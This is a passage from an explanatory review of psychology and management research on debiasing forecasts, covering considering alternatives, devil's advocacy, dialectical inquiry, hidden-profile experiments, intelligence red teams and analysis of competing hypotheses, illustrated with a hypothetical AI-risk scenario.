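The third study found a limit. It involved 115 baseball fans and concerned which of seven teams would win a Major League Baseball division in 1993. Most of the fans first explained how the Montreal Expos might win, and some then explained how another team might win. The Florida Marlins were a new team that almost nobody expected to do well.

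| What the fans explained | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A win by the Expos | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then another team they chose | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Considering a plausible alternative removed most or all of the bias, while considering an implausible one had almost no effect. A reader of the AI scenario would gain little from imagining that an asteroid destroys every data center, and more from imagining that a shortage of chips slows AI research.

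Considering one plausible alternative also led people to think of others. Fans who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher than fans who had explained only an Expos win, although they had not been asked to explain a Phillies win. The Phillies were leading at the time and went on to win the division.

In all three studies, a second explanation brought people's estimates back to roughly those of people who had explained nothing, but those estimates could also be wrong. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance in a division of seven teams, even though they ranked the Phillies slightly higher on average.

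### Other paths to the same outcome

Hirt and Markman's participants imagined different outcomes. A reader can also imagine different causes of the same outcome, such as developers losing control of a model that nobody has stolen. Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997) studied alternative causes in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood*. One of their stories was about a firefighter who died on duty (described in Niedermeier, 1999, *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making*). People judged the probability of a particular cause, such as smoke inhalation, and listed the thoughts they had while judging it. Those who considered several causes thought the given cause less probable.

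A second experiment varied how likely the alternatives were, which also affected the judgment. Dougherty and colleagues concluded that people discard causes that don't fit the facts and look for the most likely ones. Niedermeier suggests that some people may already have had a different cause in mind when they read the question, which would make smoke inhalation the alternative.

In his own four experiments, people acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a bus company whose bus had allegedly killed a dog. They generally ruled against the company less often when they could easily imagine another explanation.

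Thinking of other paths to a scenario's main outcome should lower readers' probability for the full story, but not for the outcome itself. Unpacking the outcome into several paths may even make it seem more likely.

### When reasons are hard to find

Asking readers for too many objections might backfire. A reader who struggles to think of ten ways a story could fail may conclude that there are few, and trust the story more.

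*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was predictable all along. In its second experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who were not told who won gave the side they were asked about an average 48% chance of winning. Others were told the supposed winner and estimated what chance they would have given that side without knowing. They averaged 58%. Students who listed two ways the other side could have won averaged 54%, which was not significantly different from 58%, and those asked to list ten averaged 68%. The students asked for ten listed about nine on average and found the task much harder than those asked for two did.

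Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, found a similar pattern in predictions. They asked 227 psychology students to rate, on an 11-point scale, their chances of success in a real exam. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed three ways they might do badly averaged 6.9, compared with 8.2 for students who listed nothing. A few minutes before the exam, students who tried to list 12 such ways averaged 8.0, compared with 7.0 for those who listed nothing.

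Whether asking for many thoughts backfires seems to depend on how people interpret the difficulty of coming up with them. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports that asking for 12 thoughts increased hindsight bias, but not when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. Readers who know little about AI labs may blame their lack of knowledge without being prompted.

There is also reason to doubt that the backfire is real. It is a special case of the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which people judge by how easily examples come to mind instead of by how many they find. In a 1991 experiment, people who recalled 12 examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) analyzed results from 142 papers on the effect. Replication Index's *Why Are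 Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that journals' preference for positive results could explain all the significant findings.

Four studies by Groncki and colleagues (2021), including a 661-person repeat of the 1991 experiment, support the critics. In three of the four, people found the longer task harder, as expected, but there was no evidence that this changed how confident or assertive they thought they were.

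It still makes sense to ask for two or three objections, or to let readers stop when they run out. Koriat and colleagues asked participants for all possible reasons for and against, but set no quota. Participants wrote about three reasons per question in total, and their calibration improved.

### Objections supplied by the author

Most of the successful experiments had people produce the reasons themselves, which seems to matter. Hirt and Markman cite a 1994 study by Koehler in which people who came up with their own hypotheses before making a prediction considered more alternatives, and were less overconfident, than people who evaluated a hypothesis they had been given.

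Alternatives supplied by someone else can also change judgments. Niedermeier describes a study in which people read about an unusual event along with several equally coherent explanations. They gave a particular explanation a probability of about 33% when there were three and about 20% when there were five. Dividing the probability evenly in this way is accurate only if the explanations are equally likely.

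Giving people alternatives had less effect in experiments with murder mysteries, where they first read about one main suspect and learned about others later. The later suspects did not reliably reduce people's belief that the first was guilty. Niedermeier suggests that people keep the first explanation unless a plausible alternative can replace it. A scenario resembles these mysteries if it follows one path for many pages and mentions others in an appendix.

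Research on persuasion suggests that whether the author answers the objections also matters. In a 1999 meta-analysis, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared one-sided messages with messages that mentioned opposing arguments. Messages that refuted the opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive on average than one-sided messages, and made their source seem more credible. Outside advertising, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones. Advertisements that admitted a weakness without answering it seemed more credible than one-sided advertisements and were about as persuasive.

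An author who states objections and then refutes them may therefore make readers more confident in the scenario. Unanswered objections are more likely to make readers doubt it, but the author's candor may also lead them to trust the rest of the story more. These studies measured persuasion and credibility, so they don't show whether readers' beliefs became more accurate. Most of the messages were short arguments or advertisements, so experiments that show counterarguments to readers of AI risk texts are a closer test.

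### Three ways the AI scenario could fail

A reader of the four-step AI scenario might list three plausible failures:

- A shortage of chips prevents labs from automating most of their AI research by 2029.
- A lab automates its research, but its security team stops the theft.
- A rival steals the model, but the government orders a pause instead of a race.

Any one of these would make the full story false, but their effects on the main outcome differ greatly, as the earlier table of 1,000 imagined futures shows.

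| Step in question | Chance of losing control if the step happens | Chance if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A lab automates its research | 21% | 1% |
| A rival then steals the model | 22.5% | 20% |
| The government then orders the race to continue | 30% | 15% |

By these figures, the chip shortage is a strong reason to expect developers to keep control, and stopping the theft is a very weak one. Judging by Koriat and colleagues' results, a reader who wrote down either objection would probably become less confident, but she might not lower her confidence more for the stronger one. To guard against that, she could ask, for each objection, whether developers could still lose control if it were correct.

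If the author listed the same three failures after the story, readers would probably revise their estimates less than if they had thought of the failures themselves. If the author also explained why each failure was unlikely, readers might be more confident in the full story than if they had never seen the list.

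## Do devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions?

A group can assign one of its members to raise objections to a scenario, while a reader working alone has to think of them herself. Management researchers have studied two ways of organizing such criticism, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, since 1969. In several experiments, groups that used either method made better decisions than groups that talked until they agreed. There is much less evidence that these methods make forecasts more accurate, and a critic who sincerely disagrees seems to be more useful than one assigned to disagree.

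### How the two procedures work

Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to criticize a proposal, with no obligation to offer an alternative. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having an official argue against each candidate for sainthood. *Dialectical Approach*, a short guide to generating ideas, describes a business version. A manager proposes a plan, and an appointed critic searches it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant material. The critic then writes a report or confronts the manager in front of the decision-makers.

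Dialectical inquiry means setting a proposal against a counter-proposal built on opposite assumptions. Richard Mason brought it into business planning in 1969 with *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, drawing on the philosopher Hegel's idea of a clash between a thesis and its antithesis. Mason wanted a technique that would expose the assumptions behind a plan and also suggest better ones. He tried it at a company whose top executives had split into two groups with almost opposite views of how to run it. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, describes what he did:

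1. Mason took a typical set of company data, such as profits and returns on investment.
2. He set out a plan and a counterplan, along with the assumptions behind each.
3. He presented both sides of a structured debate himself and showed that every piece of data could support either plan.
4. The executives, who had watched the debate, then worked out a new plan.

The executives had thought they were arguing about the data, but they actually disagreed about assumptions. Mason had no comparison group, however, so we can't tell from his study whether their plan was better than the one they would have reached anyway.

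In the four-step AI scenario, a devil's advocate could simply argue that labs guard their models too well for a rival to steal one. Someone using dialectical inquiry would have to reverse an assumption and work out what would follow. If the writer assumes that research speeds up greatly once AI does most of it, the counter-scenario might assume that experiments still take as long to run. Labs would then automate their research by 2029 but progress only slightly faster, so a rival would have less reason to steal a model.

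Researchers have usually compared these procedures with one of two alternatives. In the expert approach, people receive a single plan from an expert, without criticism. In the consensus approach, a group discusses the problem freely until everyone can accept a decision. Doing better than the expert approach shows only that some criticism is better than none. The consensus approach is a harder test, because people can already object during an ordinary discussion.

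### Critiques and counterplans on paper

Richard Cosier, a management researcher who doubted the value of dialectical inquiry, ran some of the first controlled experiments. In one that Simko describes, 108 business students each managed a simulated shop with two products, making decisions about prices, product mix, advertising and promotions over eight rounds. After the second round, some received an expert's plan, some a plan and a critique of it, and some a plan and a counterplan. A control group received no advice. In all three simulated markets, students who had the critique made more profit than those who had the plan alone or the two plans. They made more than the control group in two of the three.

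Later experiments used prediction tasks. Cosier and Charles Schwenk asked 96 students to predict companies' price/earnings ratios from three other figures, including the ratio of debt to equity. They concluded that a critique encourages people to examine an expert's assumptions and develop their own from the data, while two contradictory plans may encourage them to just pick one. In a further experiment by Schwenk, students given a critique, with or without a counterplan, did better than students given only a counterplan.

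That result suggests that the earlier experiments may show only that a counterplan without criticism or debate is not very useful. Chanin and Shapiro objected that dialectical inquiry should have included criticism of the plan from the start. Cosier's students also read the two plans without any debate, although debate was central to Mason's method.

Professional planners had similar trouble with counterplans. Cosier and Aplin (1980) randomly assigned 32 planners from the charity United Way of America to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions, and asked each for a report on the same case. The reports from the dialectical inquiry condition were generally the worst. Judges thought the planners who received a devil's advocate's critique took a more appropriate degree of risk. With only about eight planners per condition, this is weak evidence. The result did not surprise Simko,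 because each planner had worked alone and had nobody to argue with.

### Groups that argue

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan tested both procedures on groups of MBA students who discussed a business case. Judges rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them. According to Simko, groups that used either procedure did better than consensus groups on both measures, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions.

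However, the students in the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working with their group and more accepting of its decision. The other groups' less favorable reactions are a serious drawback for a company, because the people who make a decision often have to carry it out.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports similar results from a follow-up with middle managers. Managers using either procedure made better decisions than those in consensus groups and reconsidered their own assumptions more, but accepted their group's decisions less. This time the two procedures did equally well. Practice improved decisions and made people feel better about the process under all three approaches, and groups also reached decisions faster. A group's reaction to one awkward session may therefore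 not predict how it will react to regular debate.

Structured conflict also seems to help groups use their members' abilities. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared each group's work with what its members produced individually. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

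People don't always dislike the conflict. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) repeated the 1986 design with a computerized business game in place of the written case. Among the 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers, those using dialectical inquiry were more satisfied than those using consensus, and the researchers thought participants found the debate exhilarating. Groups using dialectical inquiry also spent more on factories and research and development. The researchers took this as a sign of long-term thinking, but spending more is not always wise, and there were only two groups of managers for each approach.

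In his dissertation, Simko tried to keep the benefit of debate while reducing conflict. He had subgroups exchange plans, so that each argued for the other's recommendations. Groups that exchanged plans performed about as well as those using ordinary dialectical inquiry, and both outperformed consensus groups. Members of the groups that exchanged plans reported significantly less conflict.

### Which procedure is better?

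Schwenk tried to settle the dispute over the two procedures by statistically combining the results of separate studies in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989). The paper's conclusions differed from those of an earlier review of the same research. According to Simko's summary, neither procedure was better than the other at introducing conflict into decisions. Later researchers cite another Schwenk review, published in 1990, as evidence that both procedures improve group decisions.

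Individual experiments since then have tended to favor devil's advocacy. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more options and made better recommendations than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert's plan. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) studied 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer.

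Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) counted 52 studies since Mason's. Case studies in real organizations supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favored devil's advocacy. Neither body of evidence is a fair test, because the early field studies didn't compare dialectical inquiry with anything else and many of the experiments left out the debate.

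Researchers also disagreed about which tasks could provide a fair test. Schweiger and Finger (1984) noted that much of the comparative research had relied on artificial prediction tasks, like the one with price/earnings ratios, and had produced inconsistent results. Their own results suggested that the order in which people saw the material could matter. If so, a critique might seem to work better than a counterplan partly because of when people read it. In a 1980 experiment, Cosier had found no overall difference between the procedures, but the order in which people faced different kinds of decisions also mattered.

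In 1981, Cosier defended laboratory experiments by asking where medicine would be if it had dismissed all research that did not involve real subjects in real settings. The following year, Ian Mitroff, who developed dialectical inquiry with Mason, raised the more basic objection that a task with a fixed set of answers did not fit the method's purpose. He saw dialectical inquiry as a way for people with a real stake in a problem to discover new options.

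Mitroff's objection has some force for business strategy, where a judge's rating of a plan is another opinion, but less for forecasting, where predictions have a right answer. The few results on accuracy are not very encouraging. In an experiment by Cosier and his colleagues, 84 MBA students made predictions using advice that either conflicted or mostly agreed. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it didn't make their predictions significantly more accurate.

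*Improving deliberation* describes a more direct test of group forecasts by the psychologist Janet Sniezek. Groups of five students saw 14 months of sales figures for a campus store and predicted the next month's sales. The dialectical groups saw the average of their members' estimates, listed every reason they could think of why sales might be higher or lower, and then agreed on a new figure. This reduced the error by 1.3% compared with the simple average, while ordinary discussion reduced it by 0.8%. Submitting the estimate of the person the group chose as its best forecaster reduced it by 7.5%. Even these chosen forecasters usually made their estimates worse by moving them toward the group's average after the discussion. The experiment was small and covered only one kind of forecast, but it does not suggest that structured argument greatly improves accuracy.

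### Does the critic have to mean it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that an assigned critic is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. All favored less than $150,000. Each then read messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them in advance.

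In some groups, everyone appeared to agree. In others, one person argued for a much larger award, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate assigned by the experimenter, using the same arguments in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

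Nemeth and her colleagues published the second experiment in 2001. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer, and an accomplice of the researchers typed in objections from a script. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate:

- The group did not know what the advocate really thought.
- The group knew that the advocate really agreed with the majority.
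- The group knew that the advocate really believed the objections.

Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could. They produced more solutions, and more creative ones, after facing a sincere dissenter than after facing any of the devil's advocates. Results did not differ among the three kinds of advocate. The most surprising result is for the advocate known to believe the assigned position, because the group read the same arguments as in sincere dissent and the only difference was that the experimenter had assigned the role. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they can't persuade that person to change position. She has the same doubt about whole teams of assigned critics, which intelligence agencies also use.

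These experiments compared different kinds of dissent, so they don't show that an assigned critic is worse than no critic. They also measured participants' thoughts and solutions rather than the accuracy of their judgments, and a person who considers both sides of an injury case may still choose the wrong award.

Other research supports Nemeth's view but suggests that a devil's advocate can still help. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Decision makers tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real differences of opinion within a group prevented this better than devil's advocacy did. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing option.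 Groups did this less when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. A devil's advocate may therefore help people express disagreements they already have.

### When each member knows something different

Groups should have an advantage over individuals when their members know different things. Psychologists test this with a "hidden profile", a problem in which each member's own information makes the best option look inferior, and it becomes obvious only when members combine what they know. In the original 1985 experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the researchers divided it among the members.

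In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six points about each candidate: three good and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. Each student privately chose a favorite, and the researchers used these choices to form the groups.

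| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three members preferred the same inferior candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when no member initially favored the best candidate. Most of these groups still chose badly, but 26% chose the best candidate, compared with 7% of groups whose members all preferred the same wrong one. That difference was only just statistically significant. Groups whose members disagreed also talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%.

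Assigned disagreement has had less success with such problems. In *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) told each member of a three-person group to argue for one of three options, regardless of their own view, and to switch options during the discussion. These groups shared more information than groups that talked freely. With practice over four tasks, they brought up more facts that only one member had known, but their decisions did not improve significantly. In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) likewise found that groups trained to avoid bias discussed more information but did not make better decisions.

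Experienced decision makers also have this problem. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar hiring problem to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organizations, in groups of three. Only about a fifth of the groups chose the best candidate, and groups tended to choose the candidate most members had preferred at the start. About half the groups used a procedure, either arguing for assigned candidates or listing the pros and cons of each. Their members were more likely to think they had weighed the pros and cons properly, but these groups made no better decisions than the others. With 47 groups, the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement. Even so, a procedure that makes people feel more careful without making them more accurate could increase overconfidence.

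However, in an experiment reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that talked freely, although they also had more personal friction. Coffeng and colleagues point out that the improvement appeared in a subset of only 25 groups, too few for a firm conclusion.

### What a reader can do alone

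In most of the earlier experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, all group members had the same information. Greitemeyer and colleagues suggest that the procedures may have worked by helping individuals make better use of what they already knew. If so, part of the benefit doesn't require a group. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals made better use of their information after reading a critique or two conflicting statements. In one, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people received the material in writing or on video before recommending strategies for a company.

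A reader of an AI scenario could therefore look for a written critique, preferably by someone who really rejects the scenario's conclusion. Nemeth's participants saw their dissenters' arguments only as text on a screen, so a critic may not need to be in the room. But the participants believed they were in a live discussion and might have to defend themselves, while a reader can ignore a published critic without embarrassment. If she can read only one, a critique is probably a better choice than a counter-scenario, because the United Way planners did poorly with counterplans.

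When a reader sees a critique may also matter. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then a written record of a discussion that contained everything they needed to find the best one. They hardly ever found it, because they had already formed a preference and judged the new facts in light of it. A reader who has already decided how likely the AI scenario is may treat a good critique the same way, so she would do better to read it before settling on a probability.

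A reader working alone with published critiques misses some of what a group offers. A critique contains only what its author thought to include, while a security engineer in the same room could answer her question about how hard it would be to steal a model. But she also avoids the social problems of group debate, since she has no colleagues to offend and no joint decision to carry out.

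## Do red teams and structured techniques help intelligence analysts?

There is little evidence that red teams or structured analytic techniques make intelligence analysts' forecasts more accurate. Agencies have used both to reduce errors in forecasts of wars and weapons programs, which analysts make from incomplete evidence. A red team is a separate group that attacks an assessment or argues from an opponent's position. Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for working through evidence, usually on paper. In the most informative experiment, correcting analysts' probabilities by arithmetic improved accuracy much more than training them in a technique.

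### Why agencies wanted formal critics

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. American analysts had seen the troops gathering but had explained the buildup as exercises or as a defense against an Israeli attack. They had a believable but mistaken account of each leader's motives. In a CIA bulletin dated the day of the attack, they reasoned that a war made little sense for Egypt's president and would be "suicidal" for Syria's.

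James Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023) describes how, after the war, director of central intelligence William Colby wrote to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that analysis needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. Colby's staff spent more than a year on a proposal, but most of the managers they interviewed disliked the idea. Some expected a devil's advocate to take increasingly extreme positions because everyone would know it was an act, a worry that Nemeth's experiments on assigned dissent later supported. One official asked what policymakers should do with a dissenting view that nobody had grounds to accept. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

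Israel went further after its official inquiry put most of the blame on military intelligence, which, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), was then the country's only source of intelligence analysis. It set up a devil's advocate office to argue against prevailing assessments, but Hamas surprised the country again fifty years later.

The 2023 attack shows that a standing critic can't guarantee a warning, but it doesn't show that the office was useless. To measure its effect on accuracy, researchers would need to know when it dissented, how often it was right, and what the analysts would have concluded without it. Correct warnings alone aren't enough evidence, because a critic who disputes every reassuring assessment will be right before each surprise attack despite being wrong the rest of the time.

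### Team A and Team B

A board of presidential advisers doubted the official estimates of Soviet nuclear forces, and in 1976 George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed to a competition between the agencies' analysts (the A Teams) and outsiders (the B Teams). Two B Teams, on missile accuracy and air defenses, worked constructively and attracted little attention. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long attack on official U.S. views of Soviet aims, and it soon leaked.

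The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that the outsiders had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But Pipes's team represented only one part of the range of opinion, and it spent much of its effort criticizing old estimates. The advisory board and the director of central intelligence had agreed that the team would write alternatives to parts of the new estimate.

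People still disagree about who was right. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Team B also argued that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) disputes this. In the interviews, former officials said that a 1968 Soviet study had found that Moscow could not win even if it struck first, and that nobody in the leadership believed otherwise. William Burr of the Archive concluded that Team B was wrong and that Team A had also misunderstood Soviet thinking.

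According to a 2012 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, Team B's assessment was the turning point between a decade in which the CIA underestimated Soviet programs and one in which it overestimated the Soviet threat. If so, the red team changed the agency's estimates without making them more accurate. But a single episode, during a political fight over relations with Moscow, can't show what red teams usually do.

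The idea returned after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Within days the CIA had set up a Red Cell. Its memos were meant to provoke thought rather than give an authoritative assessment, so they leave researchers with no forecasts to score. A 2004 law made the new director of national intelligence responsible for alternative analysis, or "red team analysis".

There seem to be no controlled experiments on whether red teams make forecasts more accurate. The case for them rests on history and argument. A commentary in War on the Rocks, for example, defends them against the complaint that they slow down military planning on the grounds that checking one's work is prudent. That is a reasonable point about plans, but it isn't evidence that a red team's criticism would make a probability more accurate.

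### How analysis of competing hypotheses works

Researchers have tested one structured technique more than most. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on a favorite explanation and collecting support for it. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". The main steps are:

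1. List all the possible hypotheses as the columns of a table.
2. List the important evidence as the rows.
3. Work along each row, rating how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis about equally well.
5. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the most contrary evidence is the least likely, and the one with the least is the most likely.
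6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, report it, and list future events that would change it.

The fifth step is the strangest because it ignores all evidence in favor of a hypothesis. Suppose analysts want to know whether a rival lab stole an AI model or built its own. Four pieces of evidence fit theft very well (+2 each) and one counts strongly against it (−2). For independent development, three of the five pieces are neutral, one fits slightly (+1) and one counts slightly against it (−1). ACH counts only the negative ratings, so it favors independent development, which scores −1 to theft's −2. With the positive ratings included, theft would score 6 and independent development 0.

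These ratings come from *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018). Mandel and colleagues think the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about falsification. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but one inconsistent fact rarely disproves a claim about a particular event. ACH also has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before the evidence came in. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that it can therefore give an incorrect answer when some hypotheses are much more likely than others at the start.

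### An experiment with 50 analysts

Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, into two groups of 25. One group took its scheduled training in ACH and then had to use the method on a test problem. The other group worked on the problem using any approach they chose and took the training afterward.

The problem concerned a prisoner from an invented region with four tribes. The analysts read that the Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. They also read how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or having a job, were in each tribe, and which of these the prisoner had. They gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe, and then the probabilities that he was friendly (Bango or Dengo) and hostile (Acanda or Conda).

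Unlike most intelligence questions, this one had a correct answer. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the probabilities are 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo. The researchers measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones.

| | Used ACH | No ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability for the four tribes (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
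| Total for friendly and hostile (should be 100%) | 95% | 98% |
| Mean absolute error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The analysts who used ACH were somewhat less coherent and less accurate than the others, although both differences could be due to chance. ACH didn't help them rank the tribes either, even though its defenders say it is meant for ranking. Both groups showed the unpacking effect described by support theory. Their probabilities added up to about the right total for two possibilities, but to far too much when the same two were split into four.

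ACH had one clear benefit. Analysts who used it were much better at recognizing which evidence was useful, but this did not help them reach the right probabilities. Analysts who judged the evidence well were noticeably more accurate than those who judged it badly if they had not used ACH, but hardly more accurate if they had. Mandel and colleagues suspect that analysts learn from ACH to examine each piece of evidence, but then combine the pieces using the crude rule it provides.

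Neither group did well. Someone who ignored all the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have had an error of about 13.5 points. Real intelligence problems rarely come with exact percentages, so a supporter of ACH could argue this was the wrong kind of test. The researchers see no reason why the method would work better on harder problems, but their experiment doesn't show whether they are right.

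### Correcting the numbers afterward

The researchers then replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest four that add up to 100%, which usually means taking the same amount off each number. In their example, an analyst answers 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. These add up to 120%, so the correction takes 5 points off each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

The table applies this correction to the tribe problem, first with those answers and then with a second invented set, whose total is closer to what the real analysts gave.

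| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo | Total | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% | 100% | 0 |
| First analyst | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 120% | 8.5 points |
| Second analyst | 30% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 160% | 15 points |
| Either one after correction | 15% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 100% | 8.5 points |

The second analyst's error falls by almost half. The first analyst's error doesn't change, because two of the numbers move closer to the truth and two move away, although the squared errors do shrink. The correction works best for people whose totals are far too high, as most of the analysts' were.

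Across all 50 analysts, correcting the answers reduced the mean absolute error from 23 points to 15, or by 35%, and removed nearly all of the difference between the two groups. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 then reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the answers of just two or three analysts. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts did not help.

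The 61% figure overstates how much the group knew. When the researchers averaged randomly generated answers, the error fell by a similar amount, because those averages settle near 25% for each tribe, which is a decent guess. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it could not do for random answers. Their averaged answers had an error of 9 points, clearly better than the 13.5 points for answering 25% every time. The experiment used only one problem with one set of correct answers, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other problems.

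### Later tests of structured techniques

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2018 experiment, 80% of the analysts without ACH training drew up a table like the one used in ACH on their own, and most of those with the training counted supporting evidence, contrary to the method's instructions. The experiment was therefore a better test of teaching ACH than of following it exactly.

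In a 2020 trial, 191 law students read about a criminal suspect and chose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were no more likely to look for evidence of innocence than students who had read about cognitive bias, and the groups gave similar ratings of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH reported using its table.

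In their first study, Dhami and colleagues gave 161 university students and staff two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, and varied only the layout. With the standard ACH table, 62% chose the hypothesis that people pick if they count only supporting evidence, compared with 67% with plain text. When the researchers turned the table on its side, so that each hypothesis had its own row, the figure fell to 39%, possibly because it is easier to read straight across all the evidence on one hypothesis.

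Their second study suggests that confirmation bias, which ACH is meant to reduce, may not be common among analysts. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, 66% weighed evidence on both sides, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

Reviews of structured techniques as a whole have reached different conclusions. A 2017 review called the evidence for ACH highly credible, but Mandel and colleagues reject that judgment because the studies were small and often had no proper control group. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016) looked at a small sample of intelligence publications and found that the few using such techniques considered a broader range of outcomes. That is useful, but analysts may still misjudge how likely each outcome is. *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (2025) reports that countries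 teach the techniques differently, so a result from one agency may not apply to another.

Manger and van der Weide (2025) came closest to testing structured techniques on real forecasts. They rated the rigor of 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces, using American standards such as clear argument and attention to alternatives. More rigorous assessments were more likely to be right about whether an event would happen, but rigor was only weakly related to the accuracy of the probabilities. The link between rigor and correct predictions may arise because better analysts do both well. All the trainees had learned structured techniques, so the study can't show what the techniques contributed.

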